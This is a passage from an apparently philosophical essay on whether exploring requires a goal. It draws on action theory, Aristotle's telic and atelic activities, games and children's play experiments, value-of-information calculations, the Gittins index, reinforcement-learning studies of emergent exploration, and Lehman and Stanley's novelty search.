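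Joy may be an exception. Scarantino and Nielsen describe a joyful person as ready for an open range of actions but not set on any particular one, which could well describe someone setting out into an unfamiliar town in high spirits. However, they count this open engagement with the world as the goal of joy, so their theory assigns a goal, though a very general one, even to the emotion that most resembles exploring.

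### Idle movements

A man absorbed in a book notices that his tongue has been moving in his mouth. He didn't decide to move it, and until now he didn't know he was moving it. Brian O'Shaughnessy calls such movements "sub-intentional acts" in *The Will* (1980). He thinks they are things the man does, unlike his heartbeat, although he doesn't do them intentionally under any description. This contradicts Davidson, who held that an action must be intentional under some description, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Helen Steward sides with O'Shaughnessy in *Sub-intentional Actions and the Over-mentalization of Agency* (2009) and argues that philosophers have tied agency too closely to beliefs, desires and intentions.

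If O'Shaughnessy and Steward are right, there is more to agency than intentional action. But the first premise is only about what people do intentionally, so these movements can't be counterexamples to it. They are relevant to the broader claim that everything a person actively does has a goal.

Even the broader claim may be consistent with some of these examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes idle, unnoticed finger movements whose goal may be to release a candy wrapper. It groups them with a spider's walk across a table as action in a "fairly weak sense", below the level at which an agent knows what she is doing and why. The goal would regulate the finger movements, which change if the wrapper sticks to the thumb and stop when it drops. Someone who shifts in her chair as her leg goes numb could have a goal of the same kind. A goal for the reader's tongue is harder to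 find. It might be relief from sitting still, but that sounds like a guess made only because the theory requires a goal.

Some idle movements resemble exploring more closely than anything on Hursthouse's list does. People run their tongues over a newly chipped tooth, or turn an unfamiliar coin over in a pocket while talking about something else. They learn the shape of the tooth or coin without necessarily having set out to, which suggests that a person can explore with no end in mind. But people don't explore in this way on purpose, so these cases fall outside the objection, as does the rapid scanning of letters on a display.

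### Picking one of several identical things

A shopper who wants a tin of soup takes one from a row of identical tins. She has a goal in taking a tin, but apparently none in taking that tin rather than the one beside it. Ullmann-Margalit, who worked out the idea with Sidney Morgenbesser in *Picking and Choosing* (1977), calls this picking. People pick when they are strictly indifferent between the alternatives, whereas choosing means deciding for reasons. Ullmann-Margalit thinks picking is pervasive, especially in commercialised societies, where life would be much harder if people tried to choose every time.

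Some shoppers who seem indifferent will have a reason for their choice, such as saving effort by taking the nearest tin, but this is unlikely to be true of all of them. If two tins are equally easy to reach, the shopper's right-handedness may explain which one she takes without being part of her purpose. Tossing a coin wouldn't remove the need to pick, because she would first have to decide which tin heads stood for.

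So picking is real, but it doesn't refute the first premise, that every action has a goal. The shopper took this tin in order to have soup, which is enough for a reason of Davidson's kind, though she had no reason to take this tin *rather* than that one. Picking is a counterexample only to the stronger claim that the goal settles every detail of how the agent acts.

This case is the most relevant to deliberate exploring. The walker usually chooses whichever street looks interesting, but sometimes two streets look equally promising and she just takes the one on the left.

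Information still matters to the walker in a way it doesn't to the shopper. The shopper is indifferent because she knows the tins are the same, so she would gain nothing by learning more about them. The walker has no preference because she doesn't know what is in either street, but she expects them to differ. If a passer-by offered to tell her what was round each corner, she might listen and then have a preference, or she might refuse because she would rather see for herself.

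Picking is also just as common among people with a definite destination. The guest on his way to the cathedral may pass a fountain on the left or the right with no reason to prefer either side. He still has a goal, so the walker's unexplained left turn does not show that she wanders without one.

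## Actions with an aim but no end point

The objection's second premise is that acting for a goal means working toward it. This seemed to fail for the walker because she was already wandering when she set out. An old distinction between two kinds of activity helps explain why.

In *Metaphysics* Theta 6, Aristotle contrasts processes that are incomplete until they reach their end with activities that contain their end all along. His test is whether statements about the action in the present and perfect tenses are true at the same time. A woman looking at a tower is seeing it and has seen it, but a woman building a tower has not yet built it, and once she has, she is no longer building it. Seeing, understanding, thinking and living well pass the test, while learning, building and slimming fail because each aims at a condition it hasn't yet reached.

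Scholars disagree about how to read this chapter, and Burnyeat (2022), in *Kinēsis vs. energeia*, describes the passage as "in (but not of)" the *Metaphysics*. Aristotle also seems to count going for a walk as incomplete, since he lists walking among the incomplete processes. But Setiya (2014), in *The Midlife Crisis*, follows Aryeh Kosman's reading, on which Aristotle means walking from one place to another. Going for a walk with no particular destination would then count as complete.

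Setiya's version of the distinction is between telic and atelic activities, from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal. A telic activity, such as walking home, proving a theorem or buying a house, has a built-in point at which it is finished. An atelic activity, such as going for a walk or spending time with friends, has no such point, so people can stop doing it but never complete it. Setiya says that people engaged in an atelic activity are not on the way to their end: "You are already there." Repetition doesn't make an activity atelic, because someone who walks home every night completes the walk each time.

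If the walker were going to the station, she could be halfway there, and a taxi would get her there sooner. If a phone call made her turn back, she would have been walking to the station without having walked to it. When she is only strolling, she can't be halfway to having strolled, a taxi wouldn't help, and if the call ends her afternoon early, she has still strolled. Strolling fits Aristotle's test slightly less well than seeing does, because one step out of the hotel is hardly a stroll. But after the first minute or so, it is true both that she is strolling and that she has strolled, and walking longer doesn't make either statement truer.

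The same steps can belong to both kinds of activity, since people sometimes stroll to the station. We could find out which aim matters to someone doing this by asking whether she would accept a lift.

An activity also doesn't become telic just because the agent has decided when to stop. In *Basic Activity*, Hornsby imagines a runner, Dawn, who decides to run until she is out of breath because she thinks it will do her good. Dawn will stop when she is out of breath, but getting out of breath isn't her goal. Hornsby also mentions people who play squash until their court booking runs out. Similarly, if the walker means to wander until her feet hurt, sore feet aren't her goal.

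An objector could accept all this and still say that people engage in atelic activities only as a means to telic ends. They stroll to recover their energy, for example, or meet friends to see a film. Setiya finds this assumption in Schopenhauer, who thought that all willing comes from a lack of something. People often do engage in atelic activities for such ends, but the claim that they always do needs an argument. Setiya blames the midlife crisis on caring too much about telic ends, because each success removes something that gave a person's life purpose. MIT News' *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis* quotes his advice that some of the things people regard as sources of meaning should be atelic. People could hardly follow this advice if they could value atelic activities only as means.

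### Goals of upkeep

Some actions aim at a condition that already exists and could be lost. A woman standing on a moving bus wants to stay upright, and someone tending a fire wants it to keep burning. Sebastian Rödl's "infinite ends" include health, which people look after without ever finishing. Setiya points out that health, unlike strolling, is not an activity.

Upkeep is separate from what it preserves. The passenger would gladly let go of the rail if the bus stopped, but the walker would not want someone else to do her strolling for her. Upkeep can also fail, as when the passenger falls over, so a goal can have a clear standard of failure even if it is never completed.

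The objector might say that the passenger does have an end she hasn't reached, which is to be upright a moment from now. But that moment comes whatever she does, and her efforts affect only whether she is still standing when it arrives. The objector is right about when the bus lurches, because the passenger is then off balance and works toward being steady again. Upkeep therefore includes periods of working toward a goal, between which the agent just keeps things as they are, and this is often how a goal works as a regulator.

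### The parts of a stroll

Some philosophers of action would defend the second premise by looking at how actions are put together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, Candace Vogler thinks that an action consists of steps toward a point where it stops. Someone making a salad chops the nuts, slices the persimmons, tosses everything with the dressing, and is done. On her view, a step is rational if it leads toward that point, and it is irrational to keep chopping nuts after the salad is finished.

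Michael Thompson has a related view, which he calls naive action theory. He argues that the basic way to explain an action is to mention a larger action it is part of, not a desire. For example, someone who is asked why they are chopping nuts might answer, "I'm making a salad." Thompson also argues that every action has further actions as parts.

This suggests a defence of the second premise. If a friend asks the walker why she is crossing the bridge, she can say, "I'm having a stroll round the town." She crosses the bridge for the sake of the stroll, so the stroll has some means-end order even though it has no end point.

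Thompson supports his claim about parts with the example of pushing a stone along a path. A man who pushes the stone to the end must first push it halfway. Thompson thinks the man also pushes it halfway intentionally, because he is pushing it to the end. The same is true of the first quarter of the path, the first eighth and so on.

Hornsby objects that the man may have no idea where the halfway point is, and that he only needs to keep track of where the stone is going. She also suspects that Thompson picked an example that suits him, since the stone has a set destination. Her own example is Clare, who goes for a run with no distance in mind, notices after a quarter of a mile that the track has distance markers, and decides to run a mile. Clare runs a mile intentionally, but she didn't run the first quarter-mile because she was running a mile.

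After an hour of following the old town walls, the walker might similarly decide to go all the way round. That would then be her goal, but it wouldn't explain her first hour of walking.

Even if Thompson is right that every action has parts, that isn't enough to defend the second premise. Vogler distinguishes reasons that concern means, such as buying the watercress for a salad, from reasons that concern parts, such as chopping the nuts. Chopping the nuts leaves less of the salad to make. But crossing the bridge doesn't leave the walker with less strolling to do, because there was never a fixed amount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "I was making a salad" doesn't imply that there was ever a salad. But "I was strolling" does imply that the speaker strolled.

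The reply is right that the walker often works toward things. As she crosses the bridge she gets nearer to the other side, and if someone closed the bridge she would fail to reach it. But these small ends change during the afternoon, and none of them is the goal of the walk.

The second premise is therefore true of actions with an end point, but not of all actions. A more accurate version would be that acting for a goal means working toward it, preserving something one already has, or already doing what one wants to do. The objector can still say that exploring has an aim, but it no longer follows that exploring is working toward a goal, since the walker may only be doing what she wants to do. "Exploring the town" can describe either kind of activity. Unlike the walker, a surveyor who has to visit every street can be halfway through.

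### Games

Games are nearly the reverse of strolling, which has an aim but no end point. Players usually have a definite end point in mind, but reaching it may not be why they play.

Bernard Suits gives the best known account of this in *The Grasshopper* (1978). A runner in a 400-metre race wants to cross the finishing line, a goal anyone could describe without mentioning racing. She could get there sooner by cutting across the grass. The rules forbid this, and she accepts them because there would be no race without them. For Suits, playing a game means trying to reach some state of affairs under rules that forbid more efficient ways of reaching it, and accepting those rules just to take part in the activity.

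Suits's account leaves open what the runner wants from the race. She may want the medal, but C. Thi Nguyen thinks that many players want the struggle itself. He calls this striving play. A striving player takes up an end because she wants to go through the means, which reverses the usual order. The abstract of *Games and the art of agency* describes this as taking on ends temporarily for the sake of an experience. Nguyen denies that the goals of games are arbitrary, because designers choose them to shape what players do. Nobody needs the ball to be in the net, but a different target would change the experience of playing.

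The Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2023), an interview with Nguyen, mentions his argument that "stupid games" prove striving play is possible, meaning that people can try hard to win without really caring about winning. In these games, failing is the fun part, but only for people who are trying to succeed. In Twister, players put their hands and feet on coloured spots until somebody falls over. Falling over is the best part, but it isn't funny if someone does it deliberately. So the players have to try to stay up, although they would be disappointed if everyone managed it.

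This is a good argument, though it may prove slightly less than Nguyen wants, since a player could care a little about winning and much more about laughing. But even that player tries much harder than her interest in winning would explain.

Twister players have goals. Each wants to stay up, corrects her balance to do so, and knows what would count as losing. So striving play does have a goal, but it is unusual because the player takes on the goal in order to have something to try to do.

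### Children who take the long way round

In *Not Playing by the Rules*, Chu and Schulz (2023) tested whether young children do something similar without an established game. They recruited the children at a museum in the United States.

Chu and Schulz began by asking whether children associate play with inefficiency. They showed 24 children, aged three to six, three stories in which two characters had the same task, and asked which character was playing. In one story, a character ran straight to a box to get a key while the other hopped round in a circle. Fourteen children picked the inefficient character every time, and nine did so in two of the three stories. Chu and Schulz call this evidence only suggestive, partly because the children had to choose one of the two characters and the inefficient behaviour was more eye-catching.

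The second experiment looked at what children do themselves. Each of 38 four- and five-year-olds fetched something twice, once to help the experimenter and once in play. On the helping trial, the experimenter said that she needed a pencil or some stickers and asked the child to get them. On the play trial, she suggested that the child play a game of trying to get them. Each child fetched pencils on one trial and stickers on the other, and the order varied. Some pencils were in a cup on a low desk, and others were stuck to the wall above the children's heads, a few of them so high that the children had to jump to reach them. The stickers were in a box at the centre of a spiral path marked on a carpet, and a child could follow the path or walk straight across it.

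In the third experiment, children searched for a ball or for a button that played music. The ball might be in a single drawer on one side of the room or in one of twelve drawers on the other, and the button might be on a toy with two buttons or a toy with eight. Starting with the smaller set is more efficient, because the child either finds the target quickly or learns that it must be in the larger set. On the first trial, the child searched to make a toy work. On the second, the experimenter proposed hide-and-seek with the other materials and asked where the child wanted to play. Chu and Schulz ran this experiment with 40 four- and five-year-olds (3A), then repeated it with another 40, plus 29 three-year-olds (3B).

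The table shows how many children chose the more costly option.

| Experiment | Age | With a practical purpose | In play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, fetching | 4–5 | 7 of 38 (18%) | 25 of 38 (66%) |
| 3A, searching | 4–5 | 9 of 40 (23%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| 3B, searching | 4–5 | 10 of 40 (25%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| 3B, searching | 3 | 17 of 29 (59%) | 22 of 29 (76%) |

The difference between the two columns is statistically significant in all three experiments among the four- and five-year-olds, but not among the three-year-olds, who often chose the larger set even when they had a practical purpose. In the second experiment, most of the evidence comes from the stickers. None of the 19 children who fetched them to help took a detour, compared with 12 of the 19 who fetched them in play. With the pencils, 7 of the 19 who were helping and 13 of the 19 who were playing took a detour, a difference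 that could be due to chance.

The children at play were not behaving randomly. All 13 who went for a pencil on the wall reached straight up for it. Of the 12 who took a roundabout way to the stickers, 11 kept to the spiral. One child went round it five times, and at one point took the stickers, put them back and set off again. In the button task, 18 of the 22 children whose searches could be judged pressed the buttons in order.

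Chu and Schulz conclude that children at play replace the usual drawbacks and rewards of their actions with new ones, then act efficiently in light of them. They call this behaviour "conditionally rational". They think people enjoy making up problems for themselves and that doing so may help them come up with new ideas. On their view, neither outside rewards nor rewards for learning fully explain play.

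The results show fairly well that children put unnecessary effort into play, but not that they chose their own goals. The experimenters chose the targets and provided the spiral and the pencils on the wall, and the children added the harder route. Chu and Schulz acknowledge this, and also that the word "game" may have encouraged the children to make things difficult. They predict that children told to do whatever they liked would have invented a wider range of goals that took extra effort.

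The search experiment has further problems. The play trial always came second, so some children may just have wanted a change. Chu and Schulz describe the older children's preference for the larger set in play as above chance in both versions, but in one version only 24 of 40 chose it, which could easily happen by chance (p = 0.27). Before the hide-and-seek search, the researchers also asked the children which set would be easier if they really wanted to find the target. Of the 54 older children who had chosen the larger set, 36 answered correctly. The other 18 may not have realised that they were making the search harder.

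The choice in hide-and-seek also has a simpler explanation. With only one drawer, the game is over almost as soon as it starts, so a child who wants to play hide-and-seek, and not just to have the ball, has a good reason to choose twelve, even though the extra searching delays finding the ball. On this explanation, she needn't have changed what anything is worth to her. She may have been engaged in an atelic activity, playing, and picked the target that would let her play for longer.

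*Explore, Exploit, Create*, a study of free play in 140 adults and a group of children, also argues that distinctively human play often consists of creating new goals. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science is more cautious, saying it is hard to be sure that a child chasing a pretend monster round the kitchen, or an adult playing solitaire, is serving any valuable end. But even if neither achieves anything worthwhile, the child is trying to catch the monster and the adult is trying to win the game.

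The research on play supports the idea that people choose goals freely, not that they act without goals. The child on the spiral had a goal in mind, and she kept to a path that she could have ignored. Play does count against the idea that people pursue a goal only because it serves something they already wanted, unless what they wanted was just to play.

The walker could turn her afternoon into a game by trying to reach the river without using a main road. She could then say how close she was, and she would fail if it got dark before she reached the river. Neither was true while she was only wandering. She could give herself such a goal for fun, but that doesn't show that she had one before.

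## Exploration as a means to a goal already held

Suppose the walker is staying in the town for a fortnight and likes to eat well. On her first evening she finds a decent restaurant near the hotel. She could go back every night, but there may be a better one two streets away, and it would be worth risking a poor dinner on the second night for the chance of twelve excellent ones. If she tries somewhere new for this reason, her exploring serves a goal she had before she arrived, because learning more about the town helps her eat well.

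The most promising way to defend the claim that exploration serves a goal the agent already had is to appeal to the value of information. This is how much better an agent can expect to do if she learns something before choosing than if she chooses without learning it.

### Trying the uncertain option

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options. Option A gives a reward of 0.5 each time. There is a 0.4 probability that option B gives 1 every time and a 0.6 probability that it gives 0 every time, so trying it once reveals which.

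With one choice left, A is better, because it pays 0.5 and B pays only 0.4 on average. With two choices left, taking A twice pays 1.0. If the agent tries B first, there are two possibilities:

- B is good (probability 0.4). She stays with it and gets 1 + 1 = 2.
- B is bad (probability 0.6). She gets nothing, switches to A and ends up with 0.5.

If she tries B first, she gets 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1 on average, so she should try it. Doing so lowers her average payoff from the first choice by 0.1 but raises her average payoff from the second from 0.5 to 0.7, because by then she knows which option is better. She cares only about the payoffs. If the payoff from the second choice went to a stranger, she would have no reason to try B.

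More generally, if there are *n* choices left and B is good with probability *p*, it is worth trying B first when *p* is greater than 1/(*n* + 1). With nine choices left, any chance above one in ten is enough. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) makes a similar point about agents that discount the future. Not much exploration is worthwhile if later rewards count for little, but a lot more is if they count for almost as much as present ones.

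The blog post *Emergent Exploration* gives another example, using AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learner that takes the course of action with the highest expected reward given its beliefs. AIXI starts in a state that gives no reward. A second state gives a reward of either 1 at every step or −1 at every step, and AIXI's beliefs make these equally likely, so for a single step moving there is no better than staying put. Over *L* steps, however, moving gains *L* if the second state is good and loses only 1 if it is bad, since AIXI can go straight back. The average gain is 0.5(*L* − 1), which is above zero whenever *L* is greater than 1, so AIXI explores even though nothing in its calculation rewards novelty.

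Information has this kind of value only if it could change what the agent does. If option B yielded either 0.4 or nothing, finding out which would be pointless, because A would be better in both cases. If someone told the agent for free what B yielded, she would no longer need to try B to find out. With two choices left, this information would raise her expected total from 1.1 to 1.4, so she should want it.

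This lets us test whether someone is exploring as a means. If the walker is looking for a restaurant, she should welcome a reliable guidebook and skip the places with bad reviews. But if she turns down the passer-by who offers to describe the streets ahead, she must want something besides information from exploring them.

### The Gittins index

When an agent has many uncertain options, comparing every possible sequence of choices soon becomes laborious. In the 1970s John Gittins showed that she can often avoid this by giving each option its own score. As Scully and Terenin (2025) explain in *The Gittins Index*, an option's score is the certain payment that would make the agent indifferent between taking the payment and pursuing the option, given that she can still take the payment later.

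Scully and Terenin illustrate this with a problem from economics called Pandora's box. An agent can pay to open as many boxes as she likes but can keep the contents of only one. She has already opened a box containing 10. Two others are closed, and each costs 1 to open. Box 1 contains 14 or nothing, with equal probability. Box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5, and otherwise nothing.

If she could open only one more box, she should choose box 1. With the 10 to fall back on, she would end up with 11 on average, against 10.6 for box 2. But she can open both. If she opens box 2 first, and box 1 only if box 2 is empty, she gets 11.4 on average, compared with 11.3 for the opposite order.

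The index leads to the better order without this comparison. For each closed box, we find the fallback *g* at which the expected gain from opening it just covers the cost:

- Box 1: ½ × (14 − *g*) = 1, so *g* = 12.
- Box 2: ⅕ × (18 − *g*) = 1, so *g* = 13.

The index of an open box is its contents, here 10. The agent always acts on the box with the highest index, so she opens box 2, then box 1 if she needs to, and takes the 10 if both are empty.

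If the choices go on indefinitely and each counts for a fraction γ of the one before, option B's index, expressed as a guaranteed payment per round, is 0.4/(1 − 0.6γ). When γ is 0, only the present round counts, and the index is 0.4, B's average payoff. When γ is 0.9, the index is about 0.87, well above the 0.5 that A pays. B's average payoff is still 0.4, and the index is higher only because the agent can stay with B if it is good and leave if it is bad.

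The agent with the boxes has one aim, to end up with as much as possible, and she follows one rule throughout, even though someone watching would say that she explores when she opens a box and exploits when she takes the 10. If all exploration were like this, the objector would be right that exploring is a way of pursuing a goal.

### Planning over beliefs

The index is optimal only when the options are independent and no option changes except the one the agent is working on. A more general method is for the agent to treat her own beliefs as part of her situation.

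Scully and Terenin give the example of an agent who repeatedly chooses one of several coins to flip and wants as many heads as possible. She doesn't know how the coins are biased. Two numbers, *a* and *b*, sum up her beliefs about each coin, and she expects heads with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). She adds 1 to *a* when the coin lands heads and 1 to *b* when it lands tails. Each flip may give her a head, and it also moves her to a new state of belief, from which she may be able to choose better. She can plan her flips by considering which states of belief they might lead to.

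According to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent that always takes the best action in this enlarged problem acts optimally given its beliefs, and this determines how much it explores. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes such an agent as choosing actions partly for their reward and partly for the information they provide, which it can use to get more reward. The agent doesn't have to trade reward off against a separate desire for knowledge, because its plan already includes the reward it expects to gain from that knowledge.

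### Agents trained only to maximise reward

These results describe ideal agents. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, asked whether an artificial agent would learn to explore if it was rewarded only for success at the task. They expected that it would if the same task recurred, the agent remembered earlier attempts, and training gave actions credit for rewards that came much later.

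They adapted Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, to estimate the value of each available action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards. The agent always took the action with the highest estimate. One task was a three-armed bandit, a kind of slot machine on which each arm pays out with its own probability. The other was a gridworld called Frozen Lake, in which the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole and earns more for getting there faster. After each episode there was a fixed chance that the payoffs or the grid would change. The researchers varied this chance so that the tasks stayed the same for longer or shorter blocks of episodes.

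The baseline on the bandit was Thompson sampling, a standard method that draws a possible payoff for each arm from its current beliefs and chooses the arm with the highest draw. As a result, it sometimes tries arms whose payoffs are still uncertain. In the table below, 0 is the average score of an agent acting at random and 1 is the score of an oracle.

| Mean block length (episodes) | Bandit, Thompson sampling | Bandit, trained agent | Gridworld, trained agent |
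|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.614 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.339 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.092 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | −0.066 | 0.043 | −0.050 |

The trained agent did better the longer the task stayed the same, and on the bandit it beat Thompson sampling at every block length. Rentschler and Roberts had expected it to win because Thompson sampling aims for good long-run results and these blocks are short. On the bandit, the agent's score fell to −0.052 when its memory was limited to the last 32 tokens (the units of text a language model processes), but with 256 it did at least as well as with 1,024. In the gridworld, where episodes are longer, cutting the memory from 1,024 tokens to 256 reduced the score from 0.670 to 0.120.

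This is what we would expect if the trained agent explored for the sake of later reward, and it may have done so. But the experiment doesn't show that a system can do without designed exploration altogether. The agent learned from a large stock of experience generated by random actions, in which every action had already been tried, so it never had to explore in order to learn. *Emergent Exploration* also warns that without some designed exploration during training, an agent may never arrive at a policy that explores well.

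A more serious problem is that Rentschler and Roberts gauge exploration mainly by reward, reasoning that an agent that doesn't explore will get stuck with whatever it finds first. But when the payoffs change after every episode, nothing the agent learns is useful later, so even an agent that explores a lot will score about 0. Thompson sampling, which explores by design, scored −0.066. We therefore can't tell from the trained agent's score of 0.043 whether it had stopped exploring or was exploring without benefit.

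Rentschler and Roberts's maps of the agent's movements are more direct evidence. Across ten trials in one grid, the agent spent 85% of the first three episodes on the starting square and the square next to it. In later episodes it reached more distant squares, including the goal. This looks like gradual exploration, though they report that in some trials the agent never found the goal or wasted time walking into walls.

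Finally, in the bandit task the agent kept exploring even when training gave an action no credit for rewards in later episodes. This is a reason for caution about the view that exploration is a means to later reward, because someone who gives no weight to the second choice has no reason to try option B.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the language model's estimates vary seemingly at random with the record it has just read, so that choosing the highest estimate works rather like Thompson sampling. They call this explanation empirical rather than theoretically established. As evidence, they show that the agent's choices differ a lot between trials at first and become more consistent as it gains experience. But each trial began with a different random record, so differences in the evidence alone might explain why the choices differed.

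A simpler possibility is that exploration is only a by-product of choosing the best-looking arm each time. If a player thinks at the start that each arm pays out half the time, and the first arm she tries pays nothing, she will now think less of it than of the others and switch to one of them. To an observer she would be exploring, even if she doesn't care about learning anything.

In the gridworld, giving no credit for later episodes reduced the score from 0.670 to 0.408. Since most of the setup stayed the same, this is the experiment's best evidence that some of the agent's exploring depended on later reward. It also suggests that much of the agent's success did not depend on later reward.

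### Scoring the best of several attempts

Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, also give agents no bonus for exploring. They argue that exploration is worthwhile only because agents can try again in similar situations, and that otherwise an agent should do what currently looks best. They therefore score a policy by its best result in several attempts.

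In one of their examples, one arm gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing, and the right-hand arm has a 0.75 chance of being the good one. With one attempt, an agent should always choose the right-hand arm. With two attempts scored by the better result, repeating the same arm gains nothing. If the agent has to use the same probabilities both times, it does best to choose the right-hand arm with probability 0.75, which raises its expected score from 0.75 to about 0.81. Nishimori and colleagues found that, on a set of small video games, a learning algorithm based on this idea explored more and scored better than a standard algorithm with a bonus for varied behaviour. On Craftax, a larger open-ended game, it was only competitive.

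Their method shows that an agent can have a reason to vary its behaviour without being rewarded for variety itself. But they get this result partly by changing the goal. An agent that wants the best of two results has a different goal from one that wants the highest total, and it has a reason to hedge that the other may lack. So the method is weaker evidence than the two-option example, in which the agent explores to get more of what she wanted from the start.

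### Novelty and expected utility

Information that is useful for one goal is probably useful for many. Similarly, the theory of instrumental convergence holds that agents with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same means, such as resources. Vendrov questioned this theory on the online forum LessWrong, in *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform*. He mentions work on novelty search, a method that selects candidates for being different rather than for getting closer to an objective. If this work is right, he suggests, "incoherent search processes pursuing novelty" will reliably outcompete agents that keep their goals stable and maximise expected utility.

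A commenter replies that seeking novelty is consistent with maximising expected utility. An agent can give novelty a high utility, or she can seek it because of what she may learn. The commenter adds that novelty is useful for most goals, because an agent who learns more can expect to be able to do more. On this view, novelty search beats objective-driven search in the experiments only because the objective-driven programs can't plan ahead. They try to improve their score at each step, much like an agent who always takes option A. The commenter admits to having read only the work's abstract.

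The same side of the discussion argues that any proof that "incoherent" search works better would give an expected-utility maximiser a reason to use it. The reply is that an agent that tries to "harness" such processes, as the commenter puts it, may end up "dissolving into" them if they really are superior. The reply also includes the objection that natural selection may not favour anything like an explicit planner when computation is scarce. The Bayesian framework has so many adjustable parts that a theorist can redescribe almost any successful procedure afterwards as an approximation to the Bayesian ideal.

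The two-option example shows that the commenter is right about consistency, because the agent prefers the unfamiliar option while still maximising expected payoff. But it doesn't follow that people seek novelty to maximise expected payoff. Similarly, people don't usually eat cake to prepare for physical activity, even though sugar is useful for most kinds of it.

The worry about redescription is also justified, though it doesn't apply equally to every use of the theory. If a man tries option B when he has one choice left, we can explain this by supposing he put the probability that B was good above 1/2. If he passes up B when he has two choices left, we can suppose he put it below 1/3. Some belief fits each choice, but if he learned nothing about B in between, no single belief fits both. So the theory does rule something out, provided we settle what the man wants and don't invent a new belief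 for every choice.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The examples all assume that the agent's goal stays the same. She adds up what she gets before and after exploring on a single scale that she has from the start. Finding an excellent restaurant fits this description, because she wanted good dinners all along. The bookbinder's workshop doesn't fit so easily, because the walker came out with a wish she didn't have when she went in. Exploring before one has a goal raises separate problems.

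The agent also needs a prior, meaning a set of probabilities for what she might find. Scully and Terenin point out that the agent in Pandora's box already knows how likely each reward is and learns only which one a box contains. The agent with options A and B knows that B's reward is either 1 or 0. But someone in an unfamiliar town may not be able to list what she could find, let alone say how likely it is. One participant in the LessWrong discussion thinks it may be a mistake to imagine "a growing mind meeting a fixed world", since the range of options may keep growing too.

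Even an agent who can list the possibilities may assign them bad probabilities and never find out. If she gives option B a one per cent chance of being good and has 50 choices left, she maximises her expected payoff by never trying it. If B is good, she misses a payoff of 1 on each of those choices. *Emergent Exploration* says that AIXI has the same problem, and that Thompson sampling offers a remedy but is no longer optimal by the agent's own beliefs. Agents that learn how to explore have a related weakness. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the example of a hypothetical robot chef that has learned to adapt quickly within the range of its training. After touching a hot surface once, it may avoid doing so again, but it is unlikely to learn to use a stove if it never saw one in training.

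Finally, the calculation can be too long for anyone to carry out. With ten options like B, each of which may be untried, good or bad, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states of belief. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) says that the number grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent plans, which rules out exact solutions to large problems. The Gittins index helps by letting the agent evaluate each option separately. But Scully and Terenin note that it is no longer guaranteed to be optimal if the options are correlated or if new ones appear arbitrarily. Both are likely in a town, where one good café may be a sign of others nearby and a side street may lead to a district the visitor had never heard of.

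A defender can reply that people don't have to do the calculation. The walker could follow a rule of thumb, such as trying new restaurants early in her stay, because it has worked on other holidays. This is reasonable and probably describes much of what people do. But then the calculation isn't evidence of why she explores. To show that she explores to get good dinners, we would have to find that she explores less when she has fewer dinners left or already has a reliable guide.

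Suppose a visitor is on the last afternoon of a two-week stay in a town and doesn't expect to come back. She could spend it in her favourite square, but she walks into a part of town she has never seen. If she is hoping to find an even better square, her exploring still serves a goal she already held, because she has a few hours left to enjoy it. But if she passes several pleasant squares without stopping and declines the offer of a map, it is hard to say what earlier goal her exploring serves. She had a good reason to explore on the second night of her stay, but that doesn't show she has the same kind of reason now.

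## Exploration as a goal in its own right

The visitor who spends her last afternoon in an unknown part of town may just like seeing new streets, in which case her exploring doesn't have to serve anything else she wants. The objector will reply that seeing new streets is then her goal. Computer scientists have had nearly the same dispute about an algorithm. Their case is easier to examine because anyone can read what the algorithm maximises, whereas it is hard to find out what a visitor really wants.

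### Novelty search

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives a full account of novelty search, an evolutionary algorithm the two had introduced three years earlier. Evolutionary algorithms score each member of a population of candidate solutions, breed new candidates from those with the highest scores, and repeat the process many times. The score normally measures how close a candidate comes to solving the problem. Lehman and Stanley think this measure often fails on hard problems because the early steps toward a solution don't look like progress. For example, someone whose fingers are stuck in a Chinese finger trap has to push them together before she can pull them out.

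Novelty search scores candidates for being different instead. In Lehman and Stanley's main experiment it works like this:

1. Each neural network in the population steers a simulated robot through a maze, and the program records where the robot ends up.
2. The program compares this place with the places where other robots ended up, including those in an archive of earlier finds. The network's novelty score is the average distance to the *k* nearest of them.
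3. If the score is above a threshold, the program adds the place to the archive.
4. The program breeds new networks from those with the highest scores and starts again.

In symbols, the score of a behaviour *x* is

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, μ₁) + … + dist(*x*, μₖ)],

where μ₁ is the most similar behaviour on record, μ₂ the next most similar, and so on. If *k* is 3 and the nearest places are 2, 3 and 7 units away, the score is 4. Once three more robots have ended up within 1 unit of the same place, it scores 1 at most. The program also checks whether any robot has reached the end of the maze, but only to decide when to stop.

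Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with two other versions of the same algorithm, one that rewarded robots for ending up close to the goal and one that chose parents at random. They ran each version 40 times on each of two mazes. On the easier maze, novelty search and the goal-based version always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, compared with about 56,000 for the goal-based version. Random selection succeeded in 21 runs. The harder maze has dead ends close to the goal, and a robot has to move away from the goal to get through. On this maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 runs, random selection in 4 and the goal-based version in 3.

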